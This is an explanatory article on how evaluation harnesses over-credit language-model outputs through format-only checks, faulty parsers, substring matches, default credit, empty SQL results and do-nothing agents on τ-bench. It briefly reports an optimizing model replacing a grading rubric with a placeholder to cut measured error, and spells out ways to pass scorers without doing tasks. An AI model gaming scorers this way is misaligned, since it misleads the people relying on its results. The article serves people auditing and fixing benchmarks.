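# Format-valid and substantively correct outputs: how evaluation harnesses over-credit open-form language-model answers

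## How an evaluation harness turns text into a score

An evaluation harness is software that sends tasks to a language model, collects and scores the answers, and reports the total score. Most published figures about what a language model can do come from a harness. The tasks usually belong to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, each stored with a correct answer called the reference answer.

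The scorer is the part of the harness that decides whether an answer counts as a success. On a multiple-choice test, it can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as the answer, without reading any text. This doesn't work for open-form answers, which the model writes in its own words or structure. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call the difficulty of scoring such answers "the Key Problem", because the same idea can be worded in many ways and the best tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the very models under test. Many commercial providers also hide their models' probabilities or limit access to them, which leads evaluators to score the text instead.

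Checking a text's format is much easier than checking its content, and some scorers check only the format. They therefore count wrong answers, and sometimes empty ones, as successes.

### One answer, five steps

GSM8K is a test of grade-school word problems. In one question from the version documented on Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* page, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to work out how much she makes a day, and the prompt includes an instruction to end with a line of the form "ANSWER:" followed by the result.

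Suppose a model answers a real question with this made-up reply: "Janet uses 7 eggs and sells the other 9 at $2 each. ANSWER: $18".

After generation, the harness extracts the final answer from the model's text. The part of the scorer that does this, called a parser, looks for "ANSWER:" and keeps what follows, here "$18". It usually uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes which characters to look for and which to keep. The parser discards the reasoning, so later steps would treat an 18 reached by mistake the same as one reached correctly.

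Normalising removes differences that should not matter. In lm-eval, the harness that Biderman and colleagues present, a task can ignore case and delete chosen characters. The documentation page *Scoring & Metrics* gives the example of deleting commas and dollar signs, which turns "$18" into "18". The scorer then compares this with the reference answer, also "18", and records a 1 for the exact match. The harness averages the ones and zeros over all questions to get the score.

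Real harnesses divide the sequence a little differently. lm-eval's page *Concepts & Architecture* lists the steps after generation as filter, score, reduce and aggregate. The filter step covers extraction and much of the tidying. The reduce step handles repeated answers to the same question, and by default counts only the first.

The extraction step is more delicate than it looks. A sample pattern in lm-eval's page *Filters* reads:

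`The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The pattern matches the words "The answer is", a space, an optional minus sign, and any run of digits, points and commas. It can fail even when the model correctly answers 18. It finds no match in "The answer is $18" because a dollar sign stands where the first digit should be. From "The answer is 18." it extracts "18." with the full stop, which does not match "18" unless a later step strips it. A second pattern on the same page must end on a digit, which fixes the full stop problem but not the dollar sign problem.

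A strict parser accepts an answer only in the requested place and form, while a lenient one searches the whole text. lm-eval can run several parsers over the same outputs and print a separate score for each, so readers can see how the choice of parser affects the score.

### Form and content

An answer is format-valid when it parses, has the required fields, and contains no placeholder text. It is substantively correct when it gives the right content, whatever its form. An answer can have either property without the other, as a small constructed task shows. The model reads "Invoice 4471, Halden Paper, total due 1,250 euros" and must return the supplier and the total as JSON, a standard notation for labelled data.

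| Answer | Format-valid | Substantively correct |
|---|---|---|
| `{"supplier": "Halden Paper", "total": 1250}` | yes | yes |
| `{"supplier": "Halden Paper", "total": 4471}` | yes | no |
| The supplier is Halden Paper and the total is 1,250 euros. | no | yes |
| I see no invoice in this text. | no | no |

The second answer has the invoice number where the total should be. A program that checks only field names and data types will pass it but reject the third answer, which a bookkeeper would accept.

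*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, removed the images from some questions to test how models would respond without them. Models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned a well-formed JSON object with an empty list of answers and a note in Japanese that the figure was missing. That response is sensible when helping a user, but it doesn't answer the exam question, so *JMed48k* counts it as wrong. A scorer that checked only for valid JSON with an answer field would have accepted it.

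A scorer can also fail to credit correct answers, as happened in *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a study of fine-tuning small models. For 167 of its 200 tasks, the scorer looked for a final line beginning "ANSWER:". Before fine-tuning, the model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200. Spot checks found responses that reasoned step by step to the correct answer but ended without that line.

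Some evaluators now judge format validity and correctness separately. In the 70 runs of *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test of how well models pick out evidence, six replies were invalid JSON, but five of them still contained a readable, valid list of the sentences the model had chosen. Two replies selected sentences that do not exist. A single pass-or-fail verdict would not have distinguished these cases. Biderman and colleagues argue that without the extraction code and raw outputs, outsiders can hardly separate a model's compliance with the format from the correctness of its answers.

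### Six routes to over-credit

Over-credit means counting a wrong or empty answer as a success. Under-credit is the opposite error, counting a right answer as a failure. Over-credit can enter a harness in at least six ways:

- The scorer checks only that something is present, such as a file, a filled field or a block of valid JSON, and never compares the content with anything.
- The parser fails on the model's answer and on the reference answer alike, returns the same "nothing found" for both, and the comparison declares them equal.
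- The right string turns up by accident inside a longer or unrelated one.
- The parser finds no answer and the code substitutes a default that can earn credit.
- The harness drops failed answers from the denominator, so that the average covers only the answers it could read.
- A grader, human or machine, gives marks for a confident tone or a tidy layout.

An accidental match needs only one careless line. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of how models give way when a user pushes back, had one language model label another's answers, and a short program then read off the label. Reduced to its essentials, the program did this:

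```python
if "CORRECT" in verdict:
    label = "CORRECT"
elif "INCORRECT" in verdict:
    label = "INCORRECT"
```

The scoring code checked each verdict for the word CORRECT before checking for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the code counted incorrect verdicts as correct. The first results showed 190 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones, giving a small model with 1.5 billion parameters an initial accuracy of 100% on trivia questions. The researchers knew this figure was impossible because they had read transcripts with wrong answers. Testing for INCORRECT first and matching only whole words fixed the error.

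Default credit is the best measured. Some questions in MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, show a picture of a part and ask whether it is defective, with the options Yes and No. One model replied "The object is a nail," and MMAD's scorer marked the reply correct. When MMAD's parser finds no option letter, the code picks the option whose spelling is most similar to the reply. The minimum similarity is set to zero, so the code always picks an option, and in this case it picked "Yes".

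In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) ran five small open models through the official scorers of eight benchmarks, then rescored the same replies after changing only the rule for unreadable ones. On MMAD, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the official rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. Pixtral-12B failed to give a letter on 489 of 1,670 questions. Its 21.2-point gain equals about 354 questions, so the official rule marked about seven in ten of its unreadable replies correct, compared with the five in ten expected from a coin flip.

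To find out what the models had answered, people read a sample of 110 replies that could not be parsed automatically, without seeing the correct answers or the scorer's verdicts. The models had committed to an option in 23% of these replies, but MMAD's scorer had credited 72% of them.

The other three models always gave clean letters on MMAD, and their scores did not change. Rambling replies alone do not distort scores. On MathVision, a test of mathematics with pictures, between 54% and 69% of replies were unreadable, the highest rates in the audit, but the effect was exactly zero because MathVision's scorer marks such replies wrong. The models were small and the questions had fixed options, so the 22-point figure should not be generalized to large models or to open-form tasks in general. A default of this kind can also lower scores. On PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, a similar closest-spelling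 rule lowered Llama's score by 19 points, mostly by overriding answers that the parser had already read correctly.

A default score can also mislead an automated search for improvements. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one language model rated code from 1 to 5 while a second rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. The second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The first model then wrote prose without any ratings, and the harness silently recorded a 3 for every item. Because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original ratings were, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the instructions with no rubric as the best version.

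Dropping failures from the denominator usually moves a score less, and it can be defensible. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, leaves out answers lost to a provider's timeout, which are hardly the model's fault. It also leaves out replies it could not parse, and reports the effect. If three such replies counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5's score would fall by 1.2 points to 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6 points to 73.7%. The effect grows with the failure rate. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-sorting dataset, Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, and removing them raised its accuracy by about three points. gpt-oss-20b had only nine unreadable replies, so removing them could barely raise its accuracy. *JMed48k* keeps every refusal and parse failure in a fixed denominator because otherwise a model could improve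 its apparent accuracy by declining hard questions.

Wahi found that language models used to grade code over-reward clean structure and descriptive comments and give too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

### How large the error gets

The following example is constructed. A harness has saved 200 answers to an extraction task, and someone has checked all of them by hand.

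| | Right | Wrong | Empty of content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-valid | 118 | 52 | 14 | 184 |
| Not format-valid | 6 | 10 (wrong or empty) | | 16 |

A scorer that checks only the format gives a score of 184 out of 200, or 92%. If it also requires the answer to be correct, the score is 118, or 59%. If it counts correct answers in any format, it adds the six that broke the format, and the score is 124, or 62%.

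The over-credit of the format check is the share of all answers that are valid but not right:

over-credit = P(valid) × (1 − P(correct given valid))

Here P(valid) is 0.92 and P(correct given valid) is 118/184, or about 0.641, so about 0.359 of valid answers are not correct. Multiplying 0.92 by 0.359 gives 0.33, or 33 points, which corresponds to the 52 wrong and 14 empty answers out of 200. The gap between the reported 92% and the 62% of answers that were right in any form is only 30 points, because the format check also rejects six right answers, worth 3 points. Comparing the two totals therefore understates how many individual verdicts are wrong.

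Partial fixes still leave the score too high. Requiring fields to be non-empty rejects the 14 answers with empty fields but still passes the 52 other wrong answers, for a score of 85%. If the harness compares content but drops the 16 invalid answers from the denominator, the score is 118 out of 184, or 64%, which is still above the share of answers that are right, whether or not their format is valid. A program that returned the same well-formed, empty object every time would get full marks from the original format check without getting any task right.

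Over-credit would leave rankings unchanged if it were the same for every model, but it seldom is, because both terms in the formula vary between models. Suppose model A gives valid answers 98% of the time and 55% of those are correct, while model B gives valid answers 90% of the time and 75% of those are correct. Then 53.9% of A's answers are both valid and correct, compared with 67.5% of B's. The format check puts A ahead by 8 points, although B is better by 13.6, because it over-credits A by 44.1 points and B by 22.5. In general, the ranking reverses whenever the model with the higher validity rate trails in accuracy on valid answers by a larger ratio than it leads in validity. Here those ratios are 1.36 (75/55) and 1.09 (98/90).

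Scorer faults can scramble rankings in real studies. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of how many worked examples to put in a prompt, found that its original parser failed on 19.5% of answers with no examples and on 76% with five. The fault would have placed Llama 3.3 70B last, though without examples it was the strongest model in the study. That fault was under-credit, however. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports errors of 32 to 41 points from its second scorer, which was written later and more hurriedly and relied on a single regular expression. The errors were large enough to distort the study's comparison of software frameworks. The main scorer avoided them because it checked each extracted letter against the options the question offered, a check the second scorer lacked. Hasan and Lwowski, who looked at default credit specifically, found no robust change of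 order when they varied only the default. The arithmetic proves that over-credit can reverse a ranking, but these studies do not show that it commonly does.

### Why a scoring bug looks like a small change

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, offer the broadest view of what goes wrong in harnesses. They collected 57 open-source harnesses from a curated list and GitHub keyword searches, keeping projects with at least 500 stars and recent activity. From the documentation they derived a common five-stage workflow: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting. They then gathered 19,638 issues, the public reports in which users describe bugs, request features or ask for help. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. The team tuned a language model until it agreed closely with the human labels, then used it to classify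 the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560 concerned running evaluations.

Scoring errors, where the code runs but computes the wrong result, account for 8.3% of those issues, or about 1,370. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%) are all more common. But at the assessment stage, where answers become scores, scoring errors are the most common problem, at 25.9% of issues, followed by missing checks at 22.5%.

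The study counts reports without weighing their severity, and a report exists only if somebody noticed a problem, so the 8.3% figure does not show that scoring is mostly sound. A crash during installation is easy to notice, but a faulty scorer still returns a number. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), on parsing faults in tests of security software, reports that the evaluation script usually runs to completion without showing an error.

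Averaging makes the fault even harder to notice. An ordinary software test passes or fails, whereas a benchmark score can take almost any value between 0 and 100%, and people expect it to change a little whenever a model or a prompt changes. In the 200-answer example, six wrongly credited answers would raise the score by 3 points. The standard error of a 62% score on 200 questions is about 3.4 points, so the bug's effect would look like chance variation. A larger test would reduce that variation but not the bug's effect, because the standard error measures uncertainty from sampling questions and doesn't account for a biased scorer. Hasan and Lwowski note that 3 points often separate first place from fifth on a competitive benchmark.

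Zhao and colleagues collected several silent bugs of this kind. A function in the Hugging Face Evaluate library was supposed to measure how well a predicted image region fits the true one by dividing their overlap by the total area they cover. The code left the wrongly covered area out of the denominator, which could raise the score but never lower it, so a prediction that labelled the entire picture "cat" would have scored perfectly on cats. The scores looked plausible, and the error surfaced only when a user checked them against another implementation. In lm-eval, a faulty metric gave Llama 3.1 8B almost perfect scores for summarising long documents until a user compared them with published results. Both this bug and the one behind the 100% accuracy on trivia questions were noticed because the scores were absurdly high, whereas an error of two or three points would have looked like a real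 improvement.

Few harnesses are equipped to catch a scoring error. Only 22.8% of the 57 harnesses include any measure of uncertainty with their scores, and only five (8.8%) can raise an alert when results get worse between runs. As Zhao and colleagues define the feature, the alert triggers when a score falls below a threshold, so it isn't designed to detect over-credit, which raises scores.

lm-eval does give each task a version number, which its developers raise when a change affects scoring, and it can log every individual answer. Biderman and colleagues urge evaluators to publish those answers so that others can recalculate the scores. Saved answers make a correction cheap. In the study with the INCORRECT bug, grading everything again took about 1,000 calls to the grading model and a few minutes, while producing the transcripts had taken hours.

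## 2018 to 2024: checkers that accepted empty, failed or accidental matches

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. A question usually has many correct queries, so comparing the model's query with the reference query character by character would reject many correct answers. Evaluators often run both queries on a test database instead and compare the results, a measure known as execution accuracy. This measure can count a wrong query as correct when both queries return nothing, because the empty results match.

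### Two empty results

Take a made-up table called staff:

| name | city | salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Bergen | 95,000 |
| Bo | Oslo | 60,000 |
| Cy | Oslo | 72,000 |

The question is who in Oslo earns more than 90,000.

```sql
-- reference query
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND salary > 90000;

-- model's query
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND salary < 50000;
```

The reference query selects people in Oslo who earn more than 90,000, while the model's query selects those who earn less than 50,000. The table contains nobody in either group, so both queries return an empty list and the scorer records a success. It would also accept a query with the condition `1 = 0`, which can never return a row. If the table had one more row, for someone named Dee who earns 98,000 in Oslo, the reference query would return Dee and both wrong queries would fail.

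A wrong query can also match the correct one by accident when both return rows. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) opens with a query that leaves out a condition on age. It returns the same people as the correct query if everyone in the table is old enough to meet that condition.

A benchmark's exposure to empty matches depends on its data. Osokin, Saparina and Yarullin (2022), in *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers*, checked how many reference queries return anything on the databases supplied with five test sets. The share was 96.7% on Spider, a 2018 benchmark that most of the field worked on, but only 51.1% on Academic and 36.5% on Yelp, which are much smaller. The scorer therefore had no content to compare for nearly two thirds of Yelp's reference queries, though the researchers seem to have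 treated a count of zero as empty.

Spider's official scorer avoided this problem because it never ran the queries. It split the predicted and reference queries into clauses and checked that the clauses matched. After adjusting the scorer for a fair comparison, Zhong and colleagues found that it wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average across 21 submitted models, and 8.1% in the worst case. The original scorer also accepted some wrong queries. It did not check constants, so a query for salaries above 10 would match one for salaries above 90,000, and a bug made it ignore the conditions that specify how to join two tables.

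### Databases that catch near misses

Write r(q, w) for the result of running query q on database w. Two queries mean the same thing if r(q₁, w) = r(q₂, w) for every possible database w. No algorithm can decide this for SQL in general, so Zhong and colleagues approximate it with a small set of databases, which they call a test suite. A model's query passes only if it gives the same result as the reference query on every database in the suite. Adding databases can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so if the suite includes the original database:

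accuracy on one database ≥ accuracy on the suite ≥ true accuracy

The suite's figure can still be too high. How far off it is depends on which databases the researchers include, and they choose them without looking at any model's answers.

They start by making near misses of the reference query, changing one thing at a time. A program moves a number up or down by one, alters a string, swaps a comparison sign or a column name, or deletes part of the query. If the reference query selects people with `age >= 34`, one near miss selects people with `age > 34`. Their results can differ only if the database includes someone aged exactly 34.

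The program then fills databases with random values, mixing in the constants from the reference query and close variants of them, so that ages of 34 and 35 appear. It checks the databases one by one and keeps only those that expose a near miss no earlier database exposed. The few it keeps form the "distilled" suite.

For Spider, the program made an average of 94 near misses per reference query and tried 1,000 random databases for each database layout, which took about a week on 16 processors. A single database exposed 95% of the near misses, and the 1,000 together exposed more than 99%. The researchers also examined 100 model-written queries on which the suite and Spider's adjusted scorer disagreed, and the suite was right every time. This is good evidence for the method, but the sample excluded any wrong queries that both scorers accepted.

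No choice of databases can correct a wrong reference query. One reference query in Spider selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. SQL expects the lower bound first, so this query returns nothing on any database. The result is still always empty if 90000 is changed to 21687, so the suite correctly treats the two queries as equivalent. A scorer that compares results would therefore credit any query that never returns a row, and would reject a query with the bounds in the right order if the database contained a city in that range.

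The first test suites also reintroduced some of the empty results they were meant to catch. Osokin and colleagues found that on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, 94.7% of reference queries returned something on the original database, but only 66.7% did so on any database in the 2020 suite, because random values seldom satisfy a demanding condition. Their new suites generate databases separately for each reference query and specifically search for at least one where the result is not empty. This raised the GeoQuery figure to 100% and cut the number of databases per Spider query from 675 to 1.8 on average. The generator still struggled with some queries, such as one for years with at least 50 concerts, which needs 50 rows that share a year. Reference queries whose result was just the number 1 also still let many wrong answers through.

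### What one database was worth in points

Osokin and colleagues used these suites for a harsher test than ordinary scoring. They had a model produce many candidate queries, kept the first one that returned the correct result on a single database, and then scored the chosen queries on the whole suite. The table gives three models' results on Spider's development questions, in percent, with and without this search.

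| Model | Search | One database | Test suite | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | no | 77.0 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
| T5-3B | yes | 94.4 | 86.9 | 7.5 |
| BRIDGE | no | 66.8 | 63.2 | 3.6 |
| BRIDGE | yes | 91.0 | 81.9 | 9.1 |
| SQ-QDMR | no | 80.4 | 72.5 | 7.9 |
| SQ-QDMR | yes | 98.0 | 84.0 | 14.0 |

The rows without search are comparable to an ordinary benchmark score, and in those rows scoring on a single database over-credited the models by 4 to 8 points. Search made the error larger for all three models, because a program that keeps trying queries until the scorer accepts one will find wrong queries that happen to pass as well as right ones. For SQ-QDMR, search added 17.6 points when scored on one database but only 11.5 on the suite. The falls of up to 14 points with search show how much selecting queries against a weak scorer can inflate a score. They are not typical of published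 scores, because the search had access to the correct result, which a model under test normally doesn't.

The fault persists. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) warns that on sparse test data many different wrong queries may return empty sets and so appear correct. It explains that benchmarks such as BIRD still use execution accuracy because it is objective, reproducible and easy to automate. It also argues that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting a slightly wrong one. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) still describes comparing results as the dominant method, and repeats that two queries with different meanings can return the same results on one database. It instead uses a language model to judge whether the query fits the question, without running any queries,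 so the score depends on that model's judgment rather than on the test data.

### When nothing equals nothing

A similar error can occur before the scorer has anything to compare. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems released with evaluation code. Each problem's reference is a worked solution with the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. A parser extracts the contents of the last box, and the function `is_equiv` checks whether two answers match.

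The function has spread well beyond its original repository, hendrycks/math on GitHub. The documentation of AG2's *autogen.math_utils.is_equiv*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, names that repository as its source. ByteDance's *math_utils.py* took its version from lm-eval, where the code sits in the folder for the same benchmark. Shortened, and with clearer variable names, ByteDance's copy does this:

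```python
def is_equiv(answer, reference):
    if answer is None and reference is None:
        print("WARNING: Both None")
        return True
    if answer is None or reference is None:
        return False
    try:
        return strip_string(answer) == strip_string(reference)
    except Exception:
        return answer == reference
```

The parser returns `None`, Python's value for "no value", when it finds no complete box. The first branch treats two missing answers as a match. Whoever wrote the branch evidently foresaw this case, since it prints a warning, but it still awards the point.

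To see how an answer gets there, suppose a harness runs the parser on both texts and passes the results straight to `is_equiv`. The reference solution in this constructed example has lost a closing brace:

```python
reply    = "I could not find the area."
solution = r"The area is $\boxed{\frac{1}{2}$."
```

The parser searches the reply, in which the model gives up on the problem, for `\boxed` and then for the older command `\fbox`. It finds neither and returns `None`. In the solution it finds `\boxed` and counts braces to locate the end of the box. There are three opening braces and only two closing ones, so the count never returns to zero and the parser returns `None` again. The function then compares `None` with `None`, prints its warning and returns `True`, which gives the reply full marks.

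This happens only when the parser fails on both texts, so it can't affect more questions than there are references the parser can't read. On an intact copy of MATH, that should be very few. The risk is greater when someone reuses the code on another dataset. If the references are unboxed numbers such as "18", the parser returns `None` for every one. A model that never boxes its answers would then score 100%, and a model that boxes every answer correctly would score zero, because a real answer never equals `None`.

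The faulty branch in `is_equiv` affects scores only if the calling code can trigger it. ByteDance's version first checks whether the model's reply contains a box, so a reply without one never reaches `is_equiv` and keeps its starting score of zero. The branch is still in the file, but this part of the program cannot trigger it. Finding the branch in a harness therefore doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong, and the calling code has to be checked too.

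### An answer compared with itself

At least one altered copy of the function has a worse problem in its last lines. It adds a second comparison, `math_equal`, which is meant to recognise answers that are mathematically equal but written differently. The `try` block tidies both texts and accepts a match by either method. The error branch below it computes the result like this, where `str1` and `str2` are the two texts under comparison:

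```python
except Exception:
    res = math_equal(str1, str1) or str1 == str2
```

The code under `except` runs when something in the `try` block crashes. It should compare `str1` with `str2`, but it compares `str1` with itself, apparently because of a one-character typo. As long as `math_equal` recognises two identical strings as equal, every answer that triggers a crash counts as correct.

`strip_string` crashes easily. One of its steps rewrites simple fractions such as 1/2 in LaTeX form by splitting the text at the slash and converting each half to an integer. This step catches only `AssertionError`, in which case it returns the text unchanged, so any other error crashes the function.

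Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{\pi}{6}` and the model answers `\pi/4`. Converting `\pi` to an integer raises a `ValueError` in Python. The code doesn't catch the error there, so it propagates to `is_equiv`, where the faulty branch compares `\pi/4` with itself and marks the answer correct. The same would happen with `x/2` or `60 km/h`. ByteDance's copy catches all errors at the conversion step and returns the text unchanged, so the comparison correctly fails.

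The problem is worse if the reference causes the crash. With a reference of `x/2`, the program compares the model's answer only with itself, so it marks practically any answer to that question correct.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often either branch runs. The first prints "WARNING: Both None" each time, so a search of the log would find every occurrence. The second prints nothing, so measuring it would require adding a logging line to the error branch and rerunning the scorer on saved answers. Without these counts, nobody can tell whether the faults have noticeably changed any published score.

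### A random letter for an unreadable reply

MMLU-Pro gives credit for unreadable answers by design, whereas the branches in the MATH code look like accidents. The benchmark has 12,032 exam questions, most with ten options, and the model reasons in free text before naming a letter. According to *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the scorer first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" and a letter. If both searches fail, it picks one of the options at random.

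With ten options, a random pick is right one time in ten. The exact figure is a little higher, because 17% of the questions have fewer than ten. The average over all questions is 9.47 options, which means that those 17% have about 6.9 each. A model whose replies never parse can therefore expect to score about

0.83 × 1/10 + 0.17 × 1/6.9 ≈ 0.108

or 10.8%. (The true value is slightly higher still if the shorter questions differ in length.) That comes to about 1,300 correct answers for a model that might have returned 12,032 blank replies. The weakest model in the 2024 results, Gemma-2B, scored 15.9%, only about five points more.

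The designers say only that the rule "ensures consistent answer provision across all evaluations", meaning that every question ends up with an answer. A better argument for it is that a model with no knowledge that answers in the right form also scores about 10.8% by guessing, so the rule gives both kinds of failure the same minimum score. But the final score then doesn't distinguish between them. The rule is also somewhat ironic, since Wang and colleagues went from four options to ten partly to cut the reward for a lucky guess from 25% to 10%.

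The rule can raise or lower a single model's score. If the reply is "Option C, clearly" and C is right, neither pattern matches, and the random pick marks the reply wrong about nine times in ten. So the rule over-credits a model overall only if fewer than about 11% of its unreadable replies contain the right answer. This is likely for a model that rambles or stops early, but not for a strong model with an unusual style.

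The rule usually distorts scores only slightly. If a tenth of a model's replies are unreadable, it adds about 1.1 points compared with marking them wrong. MMAD's closest-spelling rule distorted scores far more because it had only two options and picked one more often than the other. The designers write in the notes to their *MMLU Pro* code (2024) that different ways of extracting the answer had only a minor impact on results.

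Whether a scorer uses the random rule hardly matters for today's best models. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) page lists a top score of 92.38%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and the company has stopped running the benchmark because scores have saturated. Even if its scorer used the random rule, unreadable replies could have added at most about 0.9 points to that score, because any more of them would have produced more wrong picks than the 7.62% of answers marked wrong.

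Random picks can also lead to different verdicts when the same saved replies are scored twice, unless the harness fixes the random seed. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* test avoids this by giving no points to a reply without the requested "ANSWER:" line.

### Finding a 5 in the working

Some scorers skip extraction and check whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's text. This is fairly safe when the answer is a long name but close to useless when it is a short number.

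Suppose the question is how many boxes 45 books fill at 9 books per box, and the reference answer is 5. A model replies, "45 minus 9 is 36, so you need 36 boxes." The reply is wrong, but a checker that only searches for the character 5 will pass it, along with any other reply that repeats the question, because "45" contains a 5.

The chance of an accidental match rises quickly with the length of the solution. If the digits in a worked solution were random, n digits would contain at least one 5 with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is roughly 65% for ten digits, 88% for twenty and 99% for forty-four. A solution with several steps of arithmetic easily has that many. A two-digit reference is much less likely to match by accident. Even if twenty random digits formed one unbroken run, the chance of finding a given pair among them would be about 17%. Real digits are not random, and the numbers in a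 solution depend on one another, so these figures only indicate the scale. Later studies measured the error rates of real lenient parsers. Tests of web-browsing agents have also used string matching.

Requiring the 5 to stand alone prevents a false match inside "45" but not in a reply such as "45 / 9 = 5, and one spare makes 6." Here 5 appears by itself as an intermediate result, and the final answer, 6, is wrong. A scorer has to identify which number the model gave as its answer, and searching the whole text for a match doesn't do that.

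The matching function in the Python package llmp accepts a match in either direction. It first tidies both texts with a step called `normalize`. If that leaves one of them empty, they match only if the other is empty too. Otherwise the last line decides:

```python
return s1 in s2 or s2 in s1
```

This returns `True` if either text contains the other. A reference of "5" therefore matches an answer of "25", and an answer of "1" matches a reference of "1,250 euros". A model that answered every question with the letter "e" would match most references written in English.

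The `normalize` step creates further matches. It lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and then removes the words "a", "an" and "the". Deleting punctuation turns −5 into 5 and 2.5 into 25. Removing articles sensibly lets "the Eiffel Tower" match "Eiffel Tower", but it also turns the reference answer A on a multiple-choice question into an empty string. An empty reply then matches, while "The answer is A" fails because it becomes "answer is".

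## 2024 to 2026: agent benchmarks that passed agents for doing nothing

An agent is a language model with tools for looking things up and making changes, such as booking a flight or editing a file. Its work often ends in a changed database or website, so there may be no final answer for a parser to extract. Most agent benchmarks run each task in a simulated environment. When the agent stops, the scorer compares the state of that environment, the agent's messages, or both with a stored target. If the right outcome is no change, an agent that does nothing meets the target.

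The best-known case is τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, set 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One language model plays a customer with a request. The agent under test talks to the customer, follows a policy document and uses tools that search or alter a database. The score for a task is

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the target database. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In one retail task the customer wants to know how much money each of two options would save her, so the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

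### Why silence passes

Suppose a customer asks the airline to cancel and refund a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. The agent should refuse, so the stored list of expected database changes is empty. In many such tasks the list of required text is empty too. A simplified version of the scorer, written for illustration, looks like this:

```python
def reward(start, expected_changes, end, messages, required):
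    target = replay(expected_changes, start)
    action_ok = (end == target)
    output_ok = all(text in messages for text in required)
    return int(action_ok and output_ok)
```

Replaying an empty list of changes leaves the database in its starting state, so that state is also the target. An agent that does nothing therefore passes the first check. The second check tests whether all the required texts appear. It also passes, because there are no required texts and Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list. The agent gets full marks without reading the request, much as a wrong database query passes when it and the reference query both return nothing.

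Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues had tested, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks, so the do-nothing agent would have ranked first on them.

The do-nothing agent's 38% is 19 of the 50 tasks, and GPT-4o passed between 17 and 18 on average. Going by these counts alone, GPT-4o could have earned every pass on tasks where doing nothing was enough, so its total can't be interpreted. This doesn't mean its score was 38 points too high, since an agent that acts can fail a no-change task by making a forbidden change.

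The benchmark's measure of reliability favours the do-nothing agent even more. It is called pass^k, and it is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of k separate trials. If the agent passes c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that passes three of four trials gets 3/6, or 0.5, for k = 2. The do-nothing agent passes a task either every time or never, so the ratio is always 1 or 0 and its airline score stays at 38% however large k is. GPT-4o's retail score fell from 61% for one trial to under 25% for eight.

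Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that dumps the whole database into the conversation. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Nearly all of the airline passes were tasks that the do-nothing agent had also passed, because this agent changes nothing either. Dumping the data added one airline task and about four retail tasks. Those tasks required a short piece of text, such as "4", and the scorer only checked that it appeared somewhere.

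### Two conditions for a trustworthy score

The τ-bench results come from a wider study. Zhu and colleagues collected the benchmarks that eight AI companies had used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025, and added some that had won awards at academic conferences. Of the 78 they found, 25 were agentic, meaning that the tasks require running commands or several steps of reasoning. They studied 17 closely. They built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 yes-or-no items, from these 17 benchmarks, faults that others had reported, and their own experience. They then applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, chosen for popularity and to cover all the types of ability, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found.

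The checklist rests on two conditions, both of which must hold for a score to measure ability. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

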